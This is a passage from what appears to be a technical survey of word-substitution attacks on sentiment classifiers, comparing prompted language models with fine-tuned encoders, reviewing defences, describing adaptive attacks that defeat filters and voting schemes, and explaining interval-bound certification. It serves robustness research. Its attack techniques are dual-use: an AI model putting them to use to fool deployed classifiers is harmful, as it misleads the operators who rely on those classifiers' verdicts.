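The percentages are consistent with samples of 498 sentences for Llama and 478 for Mistral, which would give each figure a margin of error of about three to four points. Asking for confidence therefore clearly helps with Llama, but the advantage for Mistral is small enough that it could be partly due to chance.

Earlier results on BERT suggest that much of the apparent gap in robustness between it and these models comes from the attack. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.5% on film-review sentences, but it had access to scores and attacked the most important words first. When Jin and colleagues chose the words at random, BERT lost only about 18 points, as many as Llama did here. The datasets and the limits on changes differ, so this doesn't prove that the models are equally fragile.

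Some of the successes are also doubtful, because only a similarity score was used to check the meaning. The minimum was 0.84, which Chiang and Lee found too lenient to exclude even antonyms. In the example that Formento and colleagues analyse, "a refreshingly serious look at young women" becomes "a blithely serious heed at young women", and Llama's classification changes to negative. The new phrase is barely English and has lost "refreshingly", the word that expressed the praise, so a reader might also hesitate over its sentiment. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for certifying language models, has the same problem. Its opening illustration replaces "thoughtful" with "polite" in a sentence about an airline's response to delays. Calling a response polite is fainter praise, and could even be a complaint.

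With other models, stated confidence may change too little to help the search much. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested models on question answering and found in one experiment that GPT-4o's average stated confidence fell only from 91.8% to 89.5% after small changes to the text. A deployed classifier also returns only a label, so an outsider who wanted a stated confidence would have to query the same model through their own account and guess the operator's instruction.

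### Prompted models and fine-tuned encoders

The encoders that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned without robustness training classified between 33.0% (BERT-large) and 66.8% (ALBERT) of AdvGLUE's sentiment texts correctly, with RoBERTa-large at 58.5%. If AdvGLUE texts fooled GPT-3.5 in 33.0% of cases, as Xu and colleagues report, its accuracy was at most about 67%, roughly level with ALBERT. *DecodingTrust* likewise describes GPT-3.5 as on par with the best models on AdvGLUE overall, and GPT-4 as better than all of them.

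This comparison favours the prompted models. The filters kept only texts that fooled BERT and RoBERTa, so a new copy of either was bound to do badly, whereas no one had designed the texts to fool GPT-3.5. A fair comparison would require attacking each model separately, with the same substitution sets and the same number of queries, and having people check the texts that fool it. None of these studies compares a prompted model with a fine-tuned encoder in this way.

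Fine-tuned models still do well on unaltered texts. *FinSentLLM* (2025) tested models on Financial PhraseBank, a set of financial news sentences labelled positive, neutral or negative. FinBERT, a version of BERT fine-tuned for such text, reached 88.9%, GPT-4o mini 82.9% and GPT-5 80.7%. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) used the same 4,846 sentences and reported 89.0% for FinBERT and 80.4% each for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

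FinBERT had an unfair advantage, though. According to *Reasoning or Overthinking*, FinBERT's developers fine-tuned it on 3,101 sentences from this same collection, so up to 64% of the test sentences may have been in its training data. On the sentences where all the human annotators agreed, GPT-5 reached 93.5% and FinBERT 97.2%, a gap half as large as on the full set. FinBERT's lead on the full set is probably due in part to having learned how these annotators settle doubtful cases.

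*Hybrid News Sentiment Engine* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which GPT-4 cost roughly 300 to 500 times as much per document as FinBERT. An operator with a fine-tuned encoder can therefore afford to test it with a much more thorough attack, and can also try the certification methods that require access to the weights.

### Current models without a published test

We know of no published test of synonym substitution on sentiment for GPT-5 or for the leading models of October 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. One may exist, but recent robustness studies tend to use older texts or models. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses the AdvGLUE++ texts from 2023, and *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) tests BERT and a 250-million-parameter Flan-T5.

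The old scores cannot replace a new test. PromptAttack almost always failed against GPT-4o, which suggests that newer models resist clumsy alterations better, but GPT-5 failed badly under prompt injection, so we cannot assume that robustness improves with each release. Neither result measures how well a current model withstands a careful search over near-synonyms.

An operator should test one of these models before using it. An inexpensive first test is to attack a fine-tuned BERT, have people confirm the labels of the texts that fool it, and submit those texts to the language model. The dictionary attack by Enhos and colleagues is a good source of texts, since five English teachers gave the original label to an average of 95.6 out of 100 of its altered texts. Because these texts target BERT, the language model's accuracy on them is only an upper bound on its accuracy under direct attack.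 The operator should then attack the language model itself on a smaller sample, using their own instruction and a fixed model version. With 200 reviews and 26 queries each, that takes about 5,200 queries, or about 10,400 prompts if every query needs a second prompt to ask for the model's confidence.

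## Hardening the classifier by training and filtering, and why passing an attack is not proof

An operator whose classifier fails a word-substitution test can retrain it so that synonyms affect its predictions less, or add a program that replaces suspicious words before the text reaches the classifier. Both methods can raise accuracy under attack by tens of percentage points, but neither guarantees robustness, and the published gains depend heavily on how the researchers ran the attack.

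For several years, nobody could compare these gains, because each research group tested its own defence with its own synonyms and query limits. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common test for eleven defences. The attacker could choose from at most 50 replacements per word and change at most 10% of the words in an IMDB review, and no defence had access to the attacker's synonyms. Its ranking of the defences is out of date, but researchers still use many of them as baselines.

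### Adding altered texts to the training data

Data augmentation adds reworded copies of the training texts, each with the label of its original. Copies made with random synonyms teach the classifier little, since BERT already classifies the great majority of random rewordings correctly. Defenders therefore usually train the classifier, attack it by replacing words in the training texts with the synonyms that most increase its error, add the altered texts with their original labels, and train it again.

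In tests by Li and colleagues on AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, this raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 19.1% to 38.6% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, tried it on RoBERTa and found much smaller gains on sentiment. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 5.4% to 9.6% on SST-2 and from 0.5% to 2.5% on IMDB, while clean accuracy on SST-2 fell from 94.3% to 91.0%. Their gain on AG News, from 15.8% to 23.7%, was also smaller than Li and colleagues', so part of the difference comes from the set-up rather than the task.

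The three-word review from the first section shows why one round of training on found examples may not be enough. The attack found "Engrossing, well-crafted movie", with a margin of −0.1. Suppose training on this text raises the contribution of "engrossing" from 0.3 to 0.8 and leaves the other words unchanged, so the margin becomes 0.4. If "gripping" can also become "absorbing", which adds 0.35, the attacker can switch to "Absorbing, well-crafted movie" and get a margin of −0.05.

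Attacking the classifier afresh in every pass through the training data would help, but Bouri and Saoud (2025) point out in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* that generating enough adversarial texts for each pass takes a lot of computation. At the 1,134 queries per review that TextFooler originally needed, attacking all 25,000 IMDB training reviews once would take about 28 million classifications. A variant called MixADA also trains on blends of two examples to try to cover more of the perturbation space. On AG News it did slightly worse than plain augmentation, with 37.5% under TextFooler.

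### Training on shifted embeddings

Embeddings are vectors of numbers, so a training program can skip the search for words and shift the vectors directly. It looks for the weights θ that minimise the average, over all training texts, of

max L(f_θ(e(x) + δ), y) over all shifts δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here e(x) stands for the embeddings of text x, y for its correct label and L for the loss, which measures the classifier's error. The program follows the gradient of the loss for a few steps to find a harmful shift, shortening the shift whenever it exceeds ε. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at the shifted point. The basic version is projected gradient descent (PGD). FreeLB trains on several shifted versions of each text. FreeLB++, which Li and colleagues proposed alongside their benchmark, takes more steps and allows longer shifts. On AG News, it beat the best earlier defence under TextFooler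 by 13.6 points and raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points.

It doesn't matter that most shifted vectors don't correspond to any word. If the classifier is right everywhere near "gripping", and "engrossing" lies in that neighbourhood, swapping the two words can't change the prediction. The method also needs no list of synonyms. However, a few gradient steps test only a few points, so the classifier may still be wrong somewhere in the neighbourhood.

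Two other methods, ASCC and DNE (short for Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble), use synonyms to decide where to look. For each position, they consider all the vectors of the form

v = α₁e(w₁) + α₂e(w₂) + … + αₖe(wₖ), with every αⱼ ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + αₖ = 1

where w₁ to wₖ are the original word and its synonyms. These vectors make up the convex hull of the synonyms. For example, a point might be half "gripping", three tenths "engrossing" and two tenths "absorbing". The synonyms themselves are among the points, and the space between them lets the program follow gradients. According to Zeng and colleagues, both methods sample random points in the hull and use gradients to find more harmful ones. They don't check the whole hull either.

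Bouri and colleagues made the most recent broad comparison on sentiment in a 2026 paper that proposes a training method called ART. The table gives BERT's accuracy on IMDB and, where they report it, the training time per pass through the data.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 4.5 |
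| MixADA | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.6% | – |
| ASCC | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% | – |
| PGD | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% | 45.6 |
| DNE | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% | – |
| FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.0% | 21.7% | 20.4 |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 40.6% | 49.5 |
| DSRM | 93.4% | 56.3% | 54.1% | 13.2 |
| SMAAT | 92.2% | 77.9% | 60.8% | – |
| ART | 91.9% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 4.5 |

Shifting embeddings does not reduce clean accuracy here, but FreeLB++ takes eleven times as long as ordinary training. The convex-hull methods do worse than FreeLB++ on every measure of accuracy, even though they were designed specifically for synonyms, possibly because the attacker's synonyms differed from those used in training.

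DSRM estimates the risk from shifts in the data without generating adversarial texts, and SMAAT is a 2024 variant of adversarial training. ART adds a penalty to the loss:

(1 − λ) · classification loss + λ · R

The penalty R adds up limits on how strongly each output of an attention layer can react to each number in its input, so training favours attention that changes little when a word changes. If the figures are correct, ART is the most effective method in the table and is almost as fast as ordinary training.

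There are reasons to wait for a replication. ART's clean accuracy on IMDB is 91.9% in the main results but about 99.7% for most settings of λ in the appendix. The higher figure is far above BERT's usual accuracy and may refer to different data. Some other defences have no result for one or more attacks, which suggests that Bouri and colleagues took part of the comparison from earlier papers, perhaps with different attack settings. Results in this field depend heavily on set-up, and FreeLB keeps 29.0% accuracy under TextFooler in this table but only 3.5% in the tests by Zeng and colleagues, who used RoBERTa and a different configuration.

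### Undoing rare words

An operator who can't retrain the model, for example because they rent it, can use a filter that tries to repair the text instead. The best-known filter relies on the observation that adversarial replacements tend to be rare words, a pattern Hauser and colleagues also found in TextFooler's output.

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, counted how often the words in attacked IMDB reviews occurred in the training data. The words that PWWS replaced typically occurred about 1,000 times, and the replacements about 80 times. For the genetic attack, the figures were roughly 670 and 40. All four figures are geometric means, calculated from average log counts. The gap remained when they left out replacements that never occurred in the training data.

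Replacing words with synonyms tends to make a text's words rarer, even when no attack chooses the synonyms. When Mozes and colleagues replaced random words with random WordNet synonyms, the frequency fell even further than under attack, from about 2,000 to 30. This happens because the words in a review are mostly common, and most of their synonyms are less common. Rare substitutes therefore don't show that attacks seek out rare words, and a reviewer with an unusual vocabulary can also produce a text with rare words.

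Their filter, FGWS, works in four steps:

1. It selects every word that occurs in the training data less often than a set threshold.
2. For each of these words, it collects synonyms from WordNet and nearby words from a set of word vectors, and picks the most frequent candidate.
3. It replaces the original word if the candidate is more frequent.
4. It classifies the text before and after, and reports an attack if the probability of the first verdict has fallen by more than a second threshold.

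For example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and RoBERTa then classified it as negative with 56.3% confidence. After FGWS restored "smart" and "sweet", RoBERTa classified it as positive again with 99.9% confidence.

On IMDB reviews altered by PWWS, FGWS raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 41.0% to 75.4%. FGWS detected 76.4% of the successful attacks and raised a false alarm on 9.3% of unaltered reviews. It did worse on the shorter texts in SST-2, where it detected 65.6% of the PWWS attacks, with 11.4% false alarms.

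The filter raises too many false alarms to work as a detector where attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 incoming reviews were adversarial, it would catch about 76 of them and flag about 9,300 unaltered ones, so staff would have to read more than 120 flagged reviews for each attack they found. The tests used equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts, so their results don't reflect this problem. The filter is more useful if the operator ignores the alarms and classifies every repaired text. This lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered texts by only 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 points on SST-2.

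### Voting over random replacements

A different kind of filter doesn't try to identify the altered words. RS&V makes several copies of the incoming text, replaces random words in each with synonyms and takes a majority vote over the classifier's verdicts. (A later section explains how some voting schemes also yield a proof. This one doesn't.)

*Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks* (El Lel et al., 2025) presents a filter called LRSM. It makes nine copies of the input, replaces about a third of the words in each (apart from stop words) with random words from the training data instead of synonyms, and averages the classifier's predictions. The PWWS attack cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 93.5% to 4.4%, and LRSM restored it to 93%. Across all the tested combinations of attack, model and dataset, restored accuracy averaged 83.7%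 for LRSM, 75.7% for RS&V and 70.3% for FGWS.

One likely reason random words can repair a review is that most attacks stop as soon as the verdict flips, which leaves the margin only just below zero. Replacing any of the altered words, even with something irrelevant, is often enough to flip the verdict back, since the review still contains plenty of other evidence of the writer's opinion.

El Lel and colleagues also trained a small classifier to combine the verdicts of the three filters, and the best version restored accuracy to 93.17% on average. A version with slightly lower restored accuracy had the highest precision of the combinations, 81.74%. If half the test texts were unaltered, it wrongly flagged about one in five of the unaltered texts. Combining the filters also takes considerable computation, since LRSM alone requires nine classifications per text and the other two filters require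 more.

### Why such figures flatter a defence

Testing a defence with the attack used to train it measures whether the defence has learned that attack's patterns. El Lel and colleagues, for example, trained the combined filter on texts altered by PWWS, TextFooler and BAE, then tested it on other texts altered by the same three attacks. FGWS has a milder version of this problem. It looks for repairs in WordNet, where PWWS finds its replacements, so the original word is often among the candidates. Zeng and colleagues make a similar complaint about SAFER, a voting defence that uses the same synonym table as TextFooler.

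Tight limits on the attacker also help the defender. Li and colleagues allowed 50 queries per word of text, or about 10,400 for an average IMDB review. This is enough for a greedy search, but the particle swarm that changed every prediction in the tests by Enhos and colleagues used ten times as many. Li and colleagues left population-based attacks out of their comparison because these were slow and did poorly within the limit. They capped queries because almost no model stays accurate against a very large number of them, and they capped the share of changed words because attacks without such a cap are too hard to resist. Equal limits make it fair to rank defences against each other, but the ranking doesn't predict how well the top defence will hold up against someone who has a copy of the model and can query it without limit.

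The most serious flaw in these tests is that they assume an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. To test FGWS and the combined filter, the researchers attacked the classifier alone, then passed the altered texts through the defence. A real attacker would submit texts to the whole system and keep changing words until its final output changed. El Lel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the components of their defence could exploit weaknesses the components share.

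### Attacks that take the defence into account

Adapting an attack to a defence doesn't necessarily require a cleverer search. Sometimes it's enough to give an ordinary search better information.

SAFER classifies many copies of a text, each with random synonym substitutions, and takes a vote. An attacker who sees only the share of votes gets little guidance. If a replacement lowers the average margin of 100 copies from 3 to 2, all 100 may still vote for the same class, so the reported share stays at 100% and a greedy search can't detect the progress. Zeng and colleagues averaged the copies' scores instead, which makes such small changes visible. They did the same with a version of their own defence, RanMASK, that hides only 5% of the words in each copy.

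| Defence on AG News | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER, counting votes | 95.4% | 78.6% | 63.4% |
| SAFER, averaging scores | 94.6% | 26.1% | 29.0% |
| RanMASK (5%), counting votes | 93.9% | 68.6% | 63.0% |
| RanMASK (5%), averaging scores | 94.4% | 13.2% | 25.6% |

Counting votes and averaging scores are slightly different ways to classify, so the gap isn't due to the attack alone. But clean accuracy is nearly the same under both, and the choice is unlikely to make SAFER three times as robust. Most of the apparent robustness under voting probably came from hiding the feedback that guides the attack's search. Zeng and colleagues recommend averaging scores when evaluating a defence and counting votes in a deployed system, where making attacks harder is useful in itself. Even then, an attacker can use methods that need only the label.

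An overconfident classifier can hide the effect of a replacement from a search in the same way, without any voting. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) argues that some adversarial training methods owe part of their success to this effect. Suppose a replacement cuts the margin from 40 to 35. Single-precision arithmetic rounds the probability of the predicted class to exactly 1 in both cases, so the replacement appears to have done nothing. The tester can fix this by dividing the scores by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. With a temperature of 10, the margins become 4 and 3.5, and the probabilities become 98.2% and 97.1%, which the search can distinguish. The verdict stays the same for every text, because dividing by a positive constant doesn't change which score is higher. The paper found that the extra robustness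 largely disappeared after simple recalibration, and it recommends this step for every robustness test.

The obvious way to adapt an attack to FGWS is to avoid rare words. Mozes and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments by allowing only replacements about as frequent as the words they replaced. The attacks became much weaker because they had fewer candidates, so the filter might restrict even an informed attacker. But Mozes and colleagues left open whether the filter would detect the attacks that still succeeded. The filter always makes the same repairs to a given text, so an informed attacker could also run it on each draft and look for one that the classifier gets wrong both before and after repair.

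Attackers could adapt differently to filters that vote over random replacements. These filters may work because most attacks stop soon after the predicted label changes. If so, an attacker could keep replacing words until the margin for the correct label was well below zero. The resulting text would probably be harder to repair, but it would contain more changed words and be more likely to lose the original opinion.

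These cases support the advice of Vassilev and colleagues to test defences with adaptive attacks. They don't prove that training and filtering are useless. FreeLB++ and its successors may well make a classifier more robust, but a test with standard attacks can't show by how much.

### From failed attacks to upper and lower bounds

A better attack would improve these figures but couldn't settle the matter. Let m(x′) be the margin of the correct label for an altered text x′, and P(x) the perturbation space of the original x. The classifier is robust on x if

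min m(x′) over all x′ in P(x) is greater than 0

One text with a negative margin is enough to refute the claim that a classifier is robust to word substitutions in a review. Confirming the claim by trial requires testing every text the substitutions can produce, and a typical review has far too many.

Random sampling doesn't prove robustness. Suppose a tester draws 5,000 random texts from the perturbation space of a review and none of them flips the verdict. The tester can then be 95% confident that no more than about 0.06% of the permitted texts would flip it. But an attacker needs only one adversarial example, and in a space of 10³¹ texts, the median size for IMDB reviews in the work of Jia and colleagues, that bound allows about 6 × 10²⁷.

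An attack searches in a more targeted way, but it too evaluates only some of the texts in P(x), so the lowest margin it finds may be higher than the true minimum. Accuracy under attack counts a review as correctly classified whenever the search fails. It is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and failed searches cannot prove that the two are equal.

Combining published attacks can lower the upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy. On IMDB, ART's accuracy is 91.9% without an attack, 85.3% under TextFooler and 72.9% under BERT-Attack. If both attacks were run on the same reviews, ART classified at most 72.9% of them correctly under both. The share could be as low as 66.3% if the attacks succeeded on different reviews, because TextFooler flipped the verdicts on 6.6% of all reviews and BERT-Attack on 19.0%.

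A lower bound requires a different kind of calculation. A verification method computes a number that provably can't exceed the smallest margin in the perturbation space, without going through the texts one by one. If this number is above zero, the review has a certificate. If it is below zero, the method hasn't decided the case. For example, if the true minimum is 0.4, a precise method might compute 0.1 and certify the review, while a cruder one might compute −0.3 and fail to certify it, although no permitted text flips the verdict. Certified accuracy therefore never exceeds robust accuracy, and for the same texts and substitution sets

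certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Suppose a classifier mislabels 80 of 1,000 unaltered reviews, an attack flips the verdicts on another 240, and a verification method certifies 450. Robust accuracy is then between 45% and 68%. The remaining 230 reviews are undecided, and either a stronger attack or a more precise proof could settle some of them. The narrower the gap between the two bounds, the more precisely the tester knows the classifier's robust accuracy. A wide gap may mean that the attack is weak, the proof method is imprecise, or both.

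A lower bound also depends on the proof being correct. Bouri and colleagues report that ART's verdicts are provably stable for 99.4% of IMDB reviews when the embeddings shift by at most 0.1. Their proof bounds the change in the predicted class's score and requires it to be smaller than the margin, but the other class's score can rise at the same time. With a margin of 1, a fall of 0.6 in the first score and a rise of 0.6 in the second flip the verdict, even though the condition holds. The proof also needs a gradient at an unknown point between the original and shifted inputs, which they only approximate. The result may still be evidence of stability, but it isn't a certificate as defined here.

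### A proof about the wrong words

The strongest argument against relying on certificates is that most certified defences assume the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use. Li and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues, and Bouri and Saoud all raise this objection. If a certificate covers eight neighbours of a word, an attacker can look up 50, generate substitutes with BERT or misspell the word. Bouri and Saoud also consider one common proof method, interval bounds, too conservative. On this view, a classifier that has withstood many varied attacks may be a better choice than one with a proof about an unrealistic list of words.

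Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position*, a paper on AI systems in general, that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes. They also warn that the word "guaranteed" can itself create a security risk by leading users to expect more than the proof covers. An operator who hears that a sentiment classifier has 60% certified accuracy may not ask which word replacements that figure covers.

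*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification against similar doubts in the setting of attacks that shift an input by a limited distance, as in image recognition. It argues that withstanding such shifts is a minimum requirement where security matters, and that certification ends the cat-and-mouse game in which each new attack breaks the last defence. The minimum requirement carries over well to text, because a classifier that changes its prediction when "movie" replaces "film" has a problem, whatever else an attacker might try. But certification ends the cat-and-mouse game only for the words in the substitution sets.

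A certificate for unrealistic synonym sets can be nearly worthless, as the objection says, but testing with attacks has a similar problem. Accuracy under TextFooler also depends on which words are permitted, and on how well the attack searches. Suppose one classifier has 60% certified accuracy for sets of eight synonyms but only 40% accuracy when the substitutes come from BERT, while another has no certificate and 70% accuracy under several adaptive attacks that use BERT's substitutes. An operator who expects attackers to use a language model should prefer the second, although a better search may lower its 70%. No search can lower the first classifier's 60% on the same test texts, as long as the attacker stays within the sets of eight synonyms.

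## Proving robustness with interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to compute a proven lower limit on a review's margin. It replaces every number in the network with a range, from a lower limit ℓ to an upper limit u, and carries these ranges from the embeddings to the final score. A single pass through the network then covers every text in the perturbation space.

In a 2019 conference paper, Jia and colleagues adapted interval bound propagation from image classifiers to word substitution. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues presented another version for text at the same conference, in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019).

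### From a list of words to a box

The first step is to turn each substitution set into ranges of numbers. For position i of the text and coordinate j of the embedding, the limits are

ℓᵢⱼ = min e(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max e(w)ⱼ, over all words w in S(x,i)

where e(w) is the embedding of w. If embeddings had only two coordinates, these limits would draw the smallest upright rectangle that contains all the permitted words. With 300 coordinates, they define a box in 300 dimensions.

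In the additive classifier from the first section, each word contributes a single number, so each box is just a range. "Gripping" and "engrossing" give [0.3, 1.2], "well-made" and "well-crafted" give [0.1, 0.6], and "film" and "movie" give [−0.5, −0.1]. The lower limits add up to −0.1 and the upper limits to 1.7. The lowest possible margin is negative, so the review gets no certificate. This is correct because "Engrossing, well-crafted movie" has a margin of −0.1. If the operator removed "movie" from the set for "film", the lower limit would rise to 0.3, and the review would get a certificate for the four remaining texts.

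The limits are exact here because every combination of lower limits belongs to a real text. With longer embeddings, some combinations don't. Suppose the embedding of "gripping" is (2, 0), that of "engrossing" is (0, 2), and the classifier adds the two coordinates. Both words score 2. But the box runs from 0 to 2 in each coordinate, so it also contains (0, 0), which scores 0 and isn't the embedding of either word.

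### Through the layers

Each operation in the network needs a rule for computing the range of its output from the ranges of its inputs. Four rules cover most of the operations in a text classifier.

| Operation | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer, a·x + b | μ − r | μ + r |
| ReLU, max(0, x) | max(0, ℓ) | max(0, u) |
| Product, x₁x₂ | smallest of ℓ₁ℓ₂, ℓ₁u₂, u₁ℓ₂, u₁u₂ | largest of the same four |
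| Softmax weight of position c | exp(ℓ_c) / (exp(ℓ_c) + Σ exp(uⱼ)) | exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(ℓⱼ)) |

In the linear rule, μ = a·(ℓ + u)/2 + b is the output at the centre of the box, and r = |a|·(u − ℓ)/2 is the furthest the output can move from there. For example, if x₁ lies in [0.3, 1.2] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.6], then 2x₁ − x₂ has a centre and radius of 1.15, so it lies in [0, 2.3]. The lowest value, 0, comes from the smallest x₁ and the largest x₂, because x₂ has a negative weight.

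ReLU, which networks apply between linear layers, sets negative numbers to zero. Its output never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the lower and upper bounds of the input gives the lower and upper bounds of the output. The same holds for sigmoid and tanh.

The product rule is needed when both factors depend on the text. The smallest and largest products always occur at one of the four corners, where each factor is at one of its limits. If x₁ lies in [−0.5, −0.1] and x₂ in [0.3, 1.2], the corner products are −0.15, −0.6, −0.03 and −0.12, so the product lies in [−0.6, −0.03]. A dot product, such as the one between a query and a key in attention, is a sum of such products, so adding their lower limits gives its lower limit, and likewise for the upper limits.

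In the softmax rule, the sums run over all positions except c. A position gets its largest weight when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible. Jia and colleagues derived the rules for products and softmax because the earlier work on images had needed neither.

At the end of the network, the rules give a range for the margin of the correct label. If the lower limit of that range is above zero, the review is certified.

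### Why the limits can be too wide

Let x be a number between ℓ and u. Then x − x is always 0, but the interval rule subtracts the largest possible value from the smallest and the smallest from the largest, which gives

[ℓ − u, u − ℓ]

For the first word of the review, this is [−0.9, 0.9]. The rule doesn't account for both numbers coming from the same word, so it includes the case where the first x belongs to "engrossing" and the second to "gripping".

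Networks often compute something similar to x − x across two layers, and interval bounds can then be too loose. Suppose a hidden value h lies in [0, 2], the score for "positive" is h + 1 and the score for "negative" is h. The margin between them is always 1. But if the two scores get separate ranges, [1, 3] and [0, 2], the lowest margin appears to be 1 − 2 = −1. Subtracting the two formulas before inserting the ranges fixes this, but not when a nonlinear function comes between the two layers. Jia and colleagues' sentiment classifiers don't need this fix because they output a single score, positive for one label and negative for the other.

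Attention loses information in the same way. Suppose that three positions each have a score in [0, 1]. By the softmax rule, each weight then lies between about 0.16 and 0.58. The real weights always sum to 1, but the upper limits sum to 1.73. If the value at every position is exactly 1, the weighted average is also 1, yet the interval calculation puts it between 0.47 and 1.73. (The linear bounds in the next section keep more of the connection between such numbers.)

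The excess width passes to the next layer, which usually adds more. After many layers, the limits can be too far apart to show whether the review's classification is robust.

### Training on the worst case

The remedy that made interval bounds useful is to train the network with them. Jia and colleagues minimise, over all training texts,

(1 − κ) · L(x) + κ · L_max(x)

where L(x) is the ordinary loss on the unaltered text, L_max(x) is the upper limit on the loss over the perturbation space, and κ is a number between 0 and 1. The final value of κ on IMDB was 0.8. With two classes, the usual loss at margin m is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). For the three-word review, it is 0.17 at the original margin of 1.7 and 0.74 at the lowest possible margin of −0.1, so the weighted sum is 0.63. Most of that comes from the worst case, and training therefore works mainly on raising the lower limit.

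Adversarial training, described in the previous section, searches for adversarial examples and raises the margin at those it finds. Training on L_max needs no search, because L_max is an upper bound that covers every text the allowed substitutions can produce.

Training on the bounds also makes them tighter. The radius |a|·(u − ℓ)/2 appears in the loss, so the network can reduce the loss by giving less weight to coordinates where synonyms differ, or by moving the synonyms closer together. Excess width raises the loss just as much as a real weakness does, so training discourages calculations like x − x, whose bounds are much wider than the range of values they can take.

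To help with this, Jia and colleagues put a learned layer between the pretrained word vectors and the rest of the network:

e(w) = ReLU(A·v(w) + b)

where v(w) is the fixed vector, and training adjusts A and b. They draw the box after this layer, not before it. This is allowed because the layer processes each word separately, so the program can pass every word in a substitution set through it exactly. The layer can then rearrange the vectors so that a box fits them well. In the robustly trained CNN, 78.2% of the words with neighbours had smaller boxes after the layer than before it (relative to the spread of the whole vocabulary), compared with 54.5% in a CNN trained normally. When Jia and colleagues left the layer out, or drew the box before it, no CNN reached more than 52.2% certified accuracy on their development set.

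Training begins with small boxes because the worst case is hard to learn from the start. A factor ε rises steadily from 0 to 1, and the lower limit is e(xᵢ)ⱼ − ε(e(xᵢ)ⱼ − ℓᵢⱼ), with a matching formula for the upper limit. Halfway through, the range for "gripping" would be [0.75, 1.2] instead of [0.3, 1.2], and the review's lowest margin would be 0.8. The original plan was to raise κ gradually as well. The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 development reviews for four schedules. The bag-of-words model in the first column averages a review's word vectors, ignoring their order.

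| Schedule | Bag of words | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε and κ both rise | 68.8% | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| ε fixed at 1, κ rises | 46.6% | 67.6% | 43.7% |
| ε rises, κ fixed | 69.8% | 74.5% | 63.0% |
| both fixed | 66.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

Raising ε while keeping κ fixed gave the best result for all three models, though with 1,000 reviews, differences of one or two points could be due to chance. Full-size boxes with a rising κ gave the worst result for two of the models. With κ fixed, full-size boxes lowered the LSTM's result by only one point and the CNN's by nine, so the importance of a gradual start depends on the model.

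### What Jia and colleagues found

All three classifiers were small by today's standards, and none was a transformer. The CNN and the bidirectional LSTM, which reads the review in both directions, process the word vectors first and then average the results. In all three models, a two-layer network turns the average into a score.

Jia and colleagues trained each model in three ways: normally, with four randomly reworded copies of each review added to the training data, and with interval bounds. They then attacked 1,000 IMDB test reviews with a genetic search that ran for 40 generations, twice as many as Alzantot and colleagues had used. They calculated certified accuracy from the interval bounds.

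| Training | Model | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Bag of words | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| Normal | CNN | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Normal | LSTM | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Reworded copies | Bag of words | 34.6% | 3.5% |
| Reworded copies | CNN | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Reworded copies | LSTM | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Interval bounds | Bag of words | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| Interval bounds | CNN | 75.0% | 74.2% |
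| Interval bounds | LSTM | 64.7% | 63.0% |

For the CNN trained with interval bounds, robust accuracy on these reviews must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%. Only eight of the 1,000 reviews remain undecided, so a better attack or proof could not change the result much. For the CNN trained on reworded copies, robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Interval bounds are therefore of little use for certifying a classifier already trained in the ordinary way, and an operator who wants a certified classifier has to train a new one.

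The LSTM did worst of the three. Jia and colleagues suggest that its ranges widen over a long chain of steps, one for each word. A separate test by the same researchers suggests that the chain isn't always an obstacle. They trained a larger LSTM to decide whether the first and last words of a short sequence were the same, and allowed any word to replace the ones in between. It reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. But the training sequences had at most ten words, while film reviews have hundreds.

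They also tested textual entailment. One of the two models used attention between the two sentences it compared but was far simpler than a transformer. Training it with interval bounds gave a certified accuracy of 72.4% and an accuracy under attack of 73.7%. Training it on randomly reworded copies gave 70.8% under attack, but a certified accuracy of only 1.4%. The attacker could change only one of the two sentences, so there were far fewer combinations to cover than in a film review. Random rewording seems to be a much better defence for short texts than for long ones.

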